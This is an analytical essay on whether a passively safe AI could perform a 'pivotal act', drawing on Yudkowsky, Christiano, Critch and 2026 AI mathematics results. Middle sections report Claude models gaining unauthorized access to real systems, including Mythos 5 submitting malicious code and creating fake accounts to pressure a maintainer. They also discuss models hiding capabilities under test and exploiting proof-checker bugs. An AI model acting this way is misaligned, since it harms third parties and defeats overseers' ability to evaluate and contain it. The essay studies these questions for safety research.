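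One of Yudkowsky's own examples is awkward for his position. To explain what people might learn from a textbook from the future, he compares two functions used inside neural networks. Early networks mostly used sigmoids, which are complicated and transmit the training signal badly through many layers. Researchers later switched to ReLUs, which work much better and are just max(*x*, 0). By his account, the field took decades to discover, test and adopt them. He wants to show that people won't find the simple solutions to alignment in time. But the example also shows that a whole field can overlook something very simple for decades, which is a reason not to conclude much from a shorter search by fewer people.

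Christiano also accuses Yudkowsky of a double standard. Yudkowsky allows for methods that nobody can yet describe when he considers how a future AI might cause trouble. But Christiano says he tends to reject the particular methods proposed for preventing it, and to be pessimistic about any others that future researchers might find. The impossibility claim fits this description, since it denies that *any* suitable pair of system and act exists. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that an AI much cleverer than people needs only one way to win and will be better than they are at finding it, while a weak pivotal act has to satisfy several conditions at once. This justifies some difference in his confidence, but how much depends on how restrictive those conditions are.

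### The argument that doesn't need the search

Yudkowsky's best answer is that his case rests mostly on the argument that stopping every other AGI takes more power than a safe system can have, and only a little on the search. In item 7, he uses that argument to explain why the search failed.

Someone convinced by the argument about power would not have started at 30%. If they start at 5% and think the search had a 10% chance of finding a weak pivotal act if one existed, they end at 4.5%, so the search barely changes their estimate. The search also gives little evidence to someone who finds that argument unconvincing, unless it was much more thorough than the public record suggests. The case for the claim therefore depends almost entirely on premises about opponents, generalization and the dangers of superhuman minds, and those premises are better support for thinking that weak pivotal acts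 are rare than that none exist. Christiano's verdict on the list as a whole, which seems right about item 7, is that Yudkowsky has many good considerations but "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

Even a poor search supports some practical advice, though. Suppose again that someone started with a 30% credence that a weak pivotal act exists, and that the search had a 10% chance of finding one if it did. After the search fails, they think there is a 28% chance that one exists, but only about a 3% chance that another equally good search would find it (0.28 × 0.1). They would be foolish to stake everything on finding one. But they might also conclude that somebody should search much harder, which Yudkowsky's wording discourages.

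### A sharp line across a continuous range

The commenter who disliked dividing AI into strong and weak systems also objected more broadly to the idea of a pivotal act. They argued that actions can reduce danger by any amount, but the term singles out a few decisive ones and so encourages people to think up heroic deeds. The commenter called this a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. They challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

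The commenter's example was a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread, rather than by relying on one strong intervention. Firefighters might still save a plant by bringing emergency cooling, and the commenter granted that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely. But most of a plant's safety comes from more routine measures. The commenter thought the same was true of AI, and suggested looking for forces that push developers toward safety. For instance, if aligned systems perform better, companies will want alignment for commercial reasons. With enough such forces, the world might reach safety without any event that looked important when it happened.

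A defender of pivotal acts replied that AGI is new and has its own causes and effects, so people can infer little about it from the absence of pivotal acts in the past or from a general rule about complex systems. The defender argued that if this situation is an exception to the rule, people who rely on the rule will die. The defender also thought that vague plans seem more hopeful than specific ones only because nobody has had to face the vague plans' difficulties.

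The post's writer argued more moderately that people can carry out all of the many plans that sound somewhat helpful and still be in danger, so it's reasonable to ask how any set of plans would get the world out of danger. The critic agreed that this was a good question, but the two still disagreed about whether small changes generally add up.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of destroying the world this year. If the risk stays the same every year, the chance of surviving a century is about one in 38,000. If many small measures bring the risk down to 1% a year and hold it there, the chance rises to 37%, which is much better but still leaves the world likely to end. But if people manage to halve the risk every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%, even though no single year's work is decisive. So small changes can be enough if people keep making them, but a list of helpful measures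 doesn't show that they will.

The power plant is also an easier case than AI, because its owner can install every layer of defence. People who want to make AI safe have to get AI developers all over the world to install defences, including developers who don't want them.

Gradual progress in AI doesn't guarantee a gradual increase in danger either. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compared the danger to the function max(*x*, 0). If *x* starts at −50 and rises by one every month, the danger stays at zero for fifty months and then begins to climb, although *x* has risen at the same rate throughout. A developer could see several models in a row pass every safety test and then release a slightly better one that could fake its results and escape. If the commenter is right, the line between harmless and dangerous systems may be fairly sharp in reality as well as in Yudkowsky's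 vocabulary. This doesn't show that usefulness also has a sharp threshold, or that its threshold comes after the one for danger.

### Many acts by many institutions

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch uses "pivotal outcome" for a decisive change that need not be made by one actor. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed his "AI immune system" on the world, but a pivotal process if several companies and states each did part of the work, with some designing the pulse devices and others installing them in their own territory. He thinks a process would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would have to fear a laboratory that planned to change everything alone. He doesn't predict that it will succeed.

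Critch had argued in an earlier post that people reach the idea of a pivotal act by a bad inference. They begin with two premises that he accepts: AGI could wipe out humanity, and if the first project to build it safely lets the others continue, one of those others will probably wipe out humanity. They conclude that the first project should use its AGI to destroy its competitors' hardware. Critch answers that having an AGI doesn't oblige anyone to use it like that. Well before then, a company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. Critch does think humanity should have a way to destroy a runaway AI's hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to be in charge of it.

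A reader of that post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler of the world would need no technology. Real plans need some of both, and more of one makes up for less of the other. This matters for the impossibility claim because Yudkowsky assumes that whoever performs the act will have to overcome opponents. The AI can be less powerful if people have more political support, and with enough support they need no AI at all. A weak pivotal act would therefore have to lie in between, where people are willing to act but lack some modest technical means.

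Christiano goes further than Critch and calls the whole notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI can reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, by showing people convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by using up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. In his view, no single contribution has to be decisive, and searching for one that is leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI labs should do.

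Christiano objects in particular to plans in which a laboratory gains overwhelming power and uses it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers, because the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political influence has a better chance of achieving such a restriction than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. This is a modest claim, given Yudkowsky's pessimism. Christiano agrees that getting the world to refrain from building powerful AI is hard, and that governments have often failed to solve problems of this kind. He also says he doesn't know enough about government to be very confident.

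Critics of this approach have two good replies. AI that speeds up alignment research will probably speed up other AI research too, so dangerous systems may arrive sooner. And even if aligned systems are as capable as unaligned ones, attacking may be easier than defending. In one forum exchange, a defender of pivotal acts imagined that about five years after the invention of AGI, people could align systems as powerful as any in the world. The defender argued that they would still have to use those systems to perform a pivotal act immediately, or somebody's unaligned system would find a way to kill everyone. The other participant answered that the same argument applies to terrorists, who have so far failed to find a way. People respond to such threats with better defences, then with laws and treaties, and perhaps eventually with a strong world government. The participant saw little reason to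 call this process an act, since it may take a great many steps.

### How the claim could be true and matter little

Yudkowsky uses the impossibility claim to show that people must align a powerful AI. The inference runs as follows:

1. To survive, people must use AI to perform a pivotal act.
2. No passively safe AI makes a pivotal act possible.
3. So to survive, people must use an AI that isn't passively safe.

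Critch and Christiano reject the first premise. Critch accepts the second, and Christiano has no need to deny it. If many systems and institutions can each remove part of the danger, nobody has to find one act that removes all of it, so it matters little that no weak system could make such an act possible.

Joint efforts also make it hard to say what the claim means. Suppose governments could enforce a worldwide ban on AGI if they had ten tools, among them a program that spots hidden data centres, chips that report how their owners use them, and software that checks the reports. Each tool comes from a different harmless system, and the ban needs all ten. If the data-centre program arrives last, it makes the ban possible and looks exactly like the system in a weak pivotal act. If the same program arrives first, it is useful but stops nobody from building AGI. The meaning of "makes possible"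 is clear enough for one AI that melts every GPU, but not for ten tools that arrive in an arbitrary order.

Yudkowsky could treat the ten systems as one large system and ask whether that is passively safe. This is reasonable, and he warns elsewhere in the list that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as a single agent. But that warning doesn't apply to ten narrow programs that can't plan. If they were safe together, he would have to say that they could never make the ban possible, and the argument would again be about governments and data centres.

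Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve. If one project suddenly pulls far ahead of the rest, it may have little time to act and nobody to share the work with. If AI improves gradually across many projects, many institutions will have time to respond. One participant in the 2022 discussion thought that people who agreed about the speed would agree about most of the rest. Christiano is the best-known advocate of a gradual path, but a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported that he now gave it only a 40% chance, by his own demanding definition, which requires the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles within one. Progress could fail to meet this definition and still be much too gradual for one laboratory to take over the world.

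### What researchers have said about it

In 2022 eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, went through Yudkowsky's list and published their comments without names as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Item 7 was among the points that divided them most. Not everybody wrote a comment on every item, but the comments they did write on the items about pivotal acts divide like this:

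| Item | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: a weak system isn't enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6: somebody must perform a pivotal act | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7: there are no weak pivotal acts | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 9: a pivotal act requires a dangerous system | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three people who agreed with item 7 qualified their agreement. One agreed if a pivotal act meant a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action", and another if the act had to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence. The third had reservations about cooperation. The person who disagreed thought there might be engineering solutions that don't need a general-purpose agent, or that don't need AI at all. Only a solution that relied on AI would contradict Yudkowsky.

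As a group, the respondents were more opposed to item 6. They agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute danger, but not that a few actors have to do it with one sudden move. One thought Yudkowsky had the situation nearly backwards. Yudkowsky imagines a tiny group saving the world, whereas this respondent expected a tiny group to want a dangerously ambitious AGI while most of the world would prefer many limited systems. Others hoped that narrow AI could help people cooperate. These comments fit the view that item 7 is true on a strict reading but that little follows from it. The team noticed that people often agreed with one of Yudkowsky's statements but not with its implications for the risk, and that the survey had only one rating for both.

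The survey covered only eight people from one company in 2022. Its organizer later guessed, without repeating it, that the team's views had stayed about the same or moved somewhat further from Yudkowsky's. The organizer had hoped that other groups would run the survey too, but apparently none did. Published opinion may also understate disagreement. A commenter on Christiano's reply mentioned having written a private list of objections that largely matched Christiano's, including doubts that a pivotal act was the only way to stop unaligned AI. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did.

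*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, published that April by a reviewer who isn't an alignment researcher, is more critical. On item 7, the reviewer argues that pausing AI progress requires different skills from burning all GPUs or killing everybody, and that the skills needed for a pause depend on the state of the world. An AI well short of superintelligence might help persuade policymakers of the danger without being able to overpower anyone. The reviewer also thinks the term "pivotal act" misleads people into overestimating how powerful an AI must be before it can help, and would have preferred Yudkowsky to argue openly that smaller contributions won't be enough.

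The reviewer adds that companies now train models on large numbers of short tasks and use them alongside people, much as Christiano expected, and that this widens the range of safe acts AI could help with. A critic in the comments replied that such oversight may not last, since companies are racing and their models will become much more effective than their researchers. The reviewer's evidence undermines the picture of a single machine that someone asks to invent nanotechnology from scratch, but it doesn't identify a weak pivotal act. Yudkowsky rejects proposals like persuading policymakers because he thinks somebody else would still build AGI. Whether he is right depends on what the policymakers do once persuaded.

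Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. He declined to discuss Yudkowsky's case in detail, calling it a very deep worldview. Whenever he argued against one part of it, he said, he felt he would get a reply drawn from another part, "Actually what I meant was this thing instead." Shah gave no example, so this is poor evidence that Yudkowsky changes his claims when challenged. But it may help explain why experts who reject his conclusions have published so few detailed replies to individual points such as this one.

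Shah is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about gradual work on alignment. In interview excerpts published by the podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, Shah says that AI able to speed up capabilities research should speed up alignment research about as much, provided that companies spend the computing power on it. He is much less sure that AI will speed up governance work, which takes different skills, and he doubts that the people who do it will want to use AI. That is a difficulty for Critch's process and several of the DeepMind team's suggestions, which depend on governments and regulators acting in time.

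## Whether a system safe through weakness can do what people cannot

The commenter in the 2022 thread thought that a committed group of people could do anything a harmless AI could do. Chess programs are an exception, but chess has no bearing on human survival. Mathematics is a better test because AI now does a great deal of it, and Yudkowsky's circle chose a theorem-prover as its example of a system that is safe but not pivotal.

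### The boxed theorem-prover

Arbital's boxed theorem-prover comes from a dialogue in which two characters, Alice and Bob, try to confine an AI they don't trust. They go through the ways it might break out until they let it only prove theorems they chose in advance. A program checks each proof and then discards it. The proofs are in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms from which mathematicians derive almost all ordinary mathematics. The example also appears in the entry on pivotal acts now on LessWrong.

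This makes the AI's honesty almost irrelevant. If the checker works, the AI can't persuade Alice and Bob that an unprovable statement is provable. It can only withhold proofs. A hostile AI would still have some influence, since if it could prove twenty of the theorems, it could choose which ones to prove in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways. But Alice and Bob picked the theorems, and they can rely on every "yes".

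They also gain very little from the box, since nobody knows how to save the world with its answers. The box might help alignment by greatly advancing mathematics, but the entry argues that mathematical progress has many other sources, so one more would leave "the basic rules of the AI-development playing field" unchanged. An AI that uploaded fifty researchers would be different, because the world would otherwise have no uploads.

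This verdict could change, because MIRI has promised to reclassify the box if a reader finds a clever enough use for it. People would then know more about the uses of theorems, but the box and the meaning of "pivotal" could stay the same.

### What AI proved in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, all 722 took the equivalent of about 2,200 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, roughly the number of hours one person works in a year.

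About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that the code doesn't always match the paper. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

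On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who use and develop Lean and its main library, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran several independent checkers on an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

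This is quite close to what Alice and Bob had in mind, but with two large differences:

| | The boxed theorem-prover | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the theorem? | Alice and Bob | Riemann, in 1859 |
| What checks the proof? | A program | Several independent programs |
| What happens to the proof? | The checker discards it | Anyone can study it |
| Does the AI talk to people? | No | Yes, Alpöge worked with it for months |

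Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, as Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, so the box would have given them little beyond confirmation. They want the new ideas in the proof, which the box would have destroyed for safety. Yudkowsky considers it dangerous for people even to look at a superhuman mind's output, so by his standards publishing the proof gives up much of the box's protection.

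It is less clear that people couldn't have done this themselves. Nobody had managed it in 167 years, but Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced" him. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo himself considers the draft far from ready. If somebody repairs it, people will have shown that they could prove the hypothesis unaided, only later. The 2022 commenter set no time limit and could accept that.

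AI's advantage over people is easier to measure in speed. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), researchers describe how Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a multi-year community effort to do the same in 2024. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates the human labour needed for a similar job, putting OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about fluids into Lean. An old rule of thumb allows forty hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes twenty times as long, the 166-page paper would take

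40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 hours

OpenAI did it in 17. The factor of twenty is a guess, and a committed group of sixty-six people could in principle finish in a year. But Yudkowsky asks what people can do "right now", and on that reading people can't do a job that takes them a year, even though AI can do it in less than a day.

The software results are closer to practical security. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, or collections of code that other programs use, and found bugs in them that people had missed for years. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

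The guarantees apply only to 239 entry points for test programs, to inputs under 64 MB, and to a model of one kind of chip running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program that meets these guarantees could still give a password to the wrong person.

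### The effect on rivals

None of these results stopped anybody from building dangerous AI. The older Arbital list included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among events that wouldn't be pivotal, and the actual proof has given nobody a reason to reclassify it. Other laboratories still have the same chips and researchers. The security proofs might eventually make it harder to steal a model, or harder for an escaped AI to spread, but a rival that trains its own model doesn't need to steal one. The libraries are also open source, so rivals can use the improved versions.

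The mathematics may even help the rivals. After the Riemann announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should generalize to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce some that is. Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

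There is some evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research before the autumn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for a review of how far the company's models could automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

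### Whether these systems are safe because they are weak

A system like the one behind the Riemann proof could refute the commenter only if somebody showed that it is passively safe. Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium suggests that he doesn't regard such a system as immediately deadly, but he doesn't regard it as harmless either.

These are also general systems. OpenAI's manuscripts came from an internal frontier model, one of the company's most capable. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), the Riemann proof came from an unreleased Anthropic model. Neither resembles the imaginary system that scored 9 in mathematics and 0 in every dangerous skill. Claude writes proofs, but it also writes software and finds flaws in other people's code, which is much of what a hacker does.

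Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that severe misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. Only the first claim concerns weakness, and for a passively safe system it would be enough by itself.

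Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. This is close to judging that the models were passively safe.

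Jurkovic and colleagues' verdict is only a best guess, though. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. Their verdict may not apply to the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis four months later.

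Even with better methods, a model that can tell it is being tested can hide what it is able to do. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may recognize tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than the company believes. People can check a proof without trusting its author, but a test for dangerous abilities depends partly on the model to display them.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software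 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because passive safety rules out only catastrophes, and an unsuccessful attack on one software project is far from one. The incident even supports METR's reasoning in one respect. Good character can't be what makes a model safe if it will attack a stranger to finish an exercise, so if the model is safe without supervision, that must be because it can't do enough damage. But Mythos 5 was trying to break into software and manipulate people, both of which are on Yudkowsky's list of what makes a system dangerous.

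Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Neither explanation implies that the newer models are weaker. They are safer because Anthropic aligned them better if training caused the improvement, but they may not be safer at all if awareness of the test caused it.

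### Weak systems and restricted ones

The AI in Alice and Bob's box may be far cleverer than they are, because they rely on letting almost nothing out rather than on the AI being weak. The box is a safeguard, like the ones that keep Yudkowsky's nuclear core stable. In item 7, by contrast, he means safety that comes from weakness, though his phrase "do something weak enough with an AGI to be passively safe" could also describe a narrow use of a powerful machine.

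The impossibility claim therefore concerns weak systems, so a pivotal use for a strong AI in a box wouldn't strictly refute it. But it would undermine Yudkowsky's conclusion that people must align a powerful AGI to survive, since they could instead keep an unaligned one in a box and ask it for theorems.

The distinction matters in practice because containment can fail, whereas a system too weak to do harm is safe without it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In each case, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but missed the fourth because it had overlooked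 a further set of transcripts with internet access.

Alice and Bob's box is much stricter than those tests, but it depends on its checker. The checkers people use for Lean had bugs, and in 2026 AI became very good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI try this without being asked. He wrote a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof as long as set theory is sound. The volunteers who certified the Riemann proof used it.

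Con-leche is a better counterexample to the commenter's premise than any of the AI systems. At ten seconds a line, reading the 17 million lines would take one person about 47,000 hours. Almost 6,000 people could finish in an eight-hour day, but they would make mistakes. The checker does this work reliably, and it can't plan, persuade anyone or break into anything. It isn't an AI, so a defender could say that the premise doesn't cover it. But the commenter's reason was that a system with little power can't achieve much that people can't, and the checker shows that this is false as a general rule.

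Without that rule, the premise doesn't guarantee that every candidate will fail. People who believe the impossibility claim have to explain why harmless systems can't do more than people can in the specific case of stopping other AI.

### Knowing which theorem to ask for

For mathematics, the best explanation is that nobody knows which theorem would help. Stating a theorem precisely is hard even in ordinary mathematics. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right, but it allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of the main library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, in Lean. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's writer hadn't met anyone who claimed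 to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

"This AI will never cause a catastrophe" is much further from being a theorem. Someone would first have to define a catastrophe, then describe the AI and the world it acts in precisely enough for a proof to apply to them. Proofs about software libraries work because "the program doesn't crash" has an exact meaning. Even a flawless, perfectly contained theorem-prover would be of little use to people who couldn't formally state what they wanted it to prove.

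An AI that does research more freely might help with this. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that AI became superhuman at research before it gained broad autonomy in the real world, and that this order is lucky for safety. An AI that can work through 175,000 files of Lean might also be able to work out what the billions of features inside a neural network do. Snider claims only that the plan to automate safety research "still has a chance", not that AI mathematics has already made a decisive difference to alignment.

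Snider's argument is also about a strong system with fairly good alignment and some restrictions, not a weak one. Snider trusts Claude because it seems well-behaved enough to leave alone on a computer for weeks, and expects security measures to catch it if it tries to hack someone. Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a stranger. This is a reason to doubt both the alignment and the lucky order, since a model that does this already has some autonomy in the real world.

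A commenter replied to Snider that everything depends on whether there is a solution to alignment. If alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. But the commenter suspects that no alignment method would survive a superintelligence that wanted it to fail. In that case, the AI would be much more useful for building stronger AI than for making it safe. Even if an AI found a working method, whoever had it would still need to get every other builder to use it.

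## What would count as a counterexample

In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that if an AI that only proved theorems could make a pivotal act possible, building one would immediately become "the obvious line of research to pursue". *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (azsantosk, 2022) collects his remarks. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. In that case, people might build a "shallow mind" that memorized a vast number of simple proof patterns and searched through them very deeply, without grasping mathematics as abstractly as humans do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out.

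He would hardly have told this story if he thought the definition alone ruled out a weak pivotal act. But he didn't promise to accept such a case as a counterexample. He said he wouldn't know how to build the theorem-prover "without killing everybody", and that humanity would still be in danger afterwards. He worried that people prove theorems with the same faculties they use to make tools and deal with each other, so a machine that learned mathematics might learn those other skills too.

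Other parts of a test already exist, such as MIRI's promise about the boxed theorem-prover and Meehl's way of separating tests of danger from tests of usefulness. Nobody seems to have combined these parts into one procedure or bet money on the answer. A bet would be awkward because people who expect AI to kill everyone don't expect to be able to collect any winnings.

### A microbe that destroys computers

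The fullest public attempt to state conditions for a counterexample came in September 2024, when a LessWrong user called doomyeser asked whether releasing a microbe that destroys computer hardware would be a weak pivotal act. The questioner didn't recommend this, and expected it to kill a lot of people. They wanted to show that Yudkowsky's argument has a gap and to encourage others to look for something better. They set three conditions:

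1. The act prevents unaligned AGI, or delays it indefinitely or at least for a very long time.
2. The act poses no significant risk of wiping out humanity.
3. People could carry it out with technology that they can develop in the coming decades.

The questioner also allowed the act to be illegal, immoral or politically unthinkable, and to do collateral damage. It didn't have to be possible today or involve AI.

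Item 7 of *AGI Ruin* requires the AI to be harmless. Under doomyeser's second condition, the act must leave survivors but need not involve an AI, which changes the question. If people could make the microbe by themselves, they would have no reason to wait for AI, so this wouldn't be a weak pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense. If they needed an AI to design it, that AI would be able to design organisms that spread around the world, and with the wrong goals it might design one that attacked people, so the proposal fails in this case too.

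The questioner makes a better point about Yudkowsky's usual example, "burn all GPUs". It could mean burning at least all the GPUs or burning only the GPUs, and the second is much harder. Yudkowsky's nanomachines are so hard to align because they have to find GPUs, and machines that destroyed things indiscriminately wouldn't have to distinguish GPUs from anything else. How powerful an AI has to be therefore depends partly on how much damage people will accept, and Yudkowsky doesn't set a limit in item 7.

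Most people who replied said the microbe wouldn't work. Commenters objected that the research the questioner cited described something much more limited, that spreading such a microbe over the whole planet is far beyond anyone's ability, and that manufacturers could build computers from materials it didn't attack. One added that a microbe destructive enough to rule this out would also destroy things people need to survive, so it would fail the second condition.

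One commenter objected to the definition instead. Because there are several obvious ways to collapse civilization without killing everyone, they thought Yudkowsky didn't count collapse as a weak pivotal act. Another pointed out that an asteroid of the right size would have the same effect as the microbe.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky doesn't rule out acts that would make civilization collapse. In the version of the list that MIRI hosts, he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and he would accept a large risk of killing more than a billion people. Someone with these standards can't easily reject an act just because it would ruin civilization. But he is describing what he would settle for from a powerful AGI, and he doesn't say a collapse would be pivotal. The older Arbital list is a little stricter. It includes preventing all hostile superintelligences, and adds that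 "in the nice case" this would cause only acceptable collateral damage.

A defender of the impossibility claim can reject a collapse as a counterexample by using conditions that Yudkowsky had already stated, which is better than adding a new rule against collapse. If there are obvious ways to cause a collapse, people can already do it without AI. The survivors might also rebuild, as people would after a strike on every chip factory.

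### An act that leaves the outcome open

Under the definition in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an act can qualify by making a good outcome far more likely, even if it doesn't guarantee one. So uploading the fifty researchers could qualify even though they might still fail to solve alignment. Thomas Cederborg, a LessWrong writer, built a more extreme case to show how little a pivotal act may settle.

In Cederborg's scenario, somebody called Dave launches an AI that permanently shuts down every competing project. Without it, another AI would almost certainly have killed everyone soon. Dave's AI also guarantees that a later, more powerful AI will have whatever goals people choose for it. But people have to choose quickly, for reasons unrelated to competitors. One of the proposed goals has a flaw that nobody has noticed. If people choose it, the later AI will give them long and pleasant lives but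 gently discourage them from continuing, and humanity will die out within a few dozen generations.

Cederborg argues that Dave performed a pivotal act, even though humanity may still go extinct and has little time to prevent it. The act qualifies under Arbital's definition because it gave humanity a reasonable chance of survival when extinction had been nearly certain. It also qualifies under item 7 because no other AGI can now destroy the world.

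Cederborg was less sure about the limited AI in the original post. That AI would also have shut down its competitors, but it might have raised the chance that somebody would successfully build an AI with terrible goals, which could be worse than extinction. Arbital's definition covers only events that make a large *positive* difference, so Cederborg concluded that launching this AI might not be pivotal, and changed the post's title. A commenter added that nobody may be able to tell in advance whether an act would be pivotal.

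Arbital's definition would work poorly in a test because judges would have to predict the next billion years and decide whether they approved of them. With the condition in item 7, they only have to predict whether somebody else's AGI destroys the world within a stated time. They can argue separately about whether the act was a good idea.

### What to settle beforehand

The two sides would have to agree on six things before anyone proposes an act, because a bad choice on any of them can decide the result in advance. In the table, a choice makes the impossibility claim trivially true if it excludes every proposal, and trivially false if it allows proposals that neither side would regard as a discovery.

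| What to settle | Trivially true if | Trivially false if | Open if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system and its outputs | Nobody may use the outputs | Any program that could exist in principle counts | The proposer names a system that people could build in time, and everything it may output |
| Safety | "Safe" means unable to help with a pivotal act | Any well-aligned system counts as safe | Testers measure what the system could do with harmful goals and no restraints |
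| Length of delay | The act must stop AGI forever, with certainty | An hour is enough | The act must probably hold off AGI for a stated number of years |
| What people can do without AI | They have unlimited time | Any small help from AI counts as making the act possible | They have the same deadline, money and political support as they would with the AI |
| Tolerated harm | Nobody may lose anything, even money | Anything short of extinction is acceptable, and the act need not involve AI | Both sides agree on a limit for deaths and damage |
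| The judge | A defender may add conditions later | The proposer decides | Somebody whom both sides chose applies rules they published beforehand |

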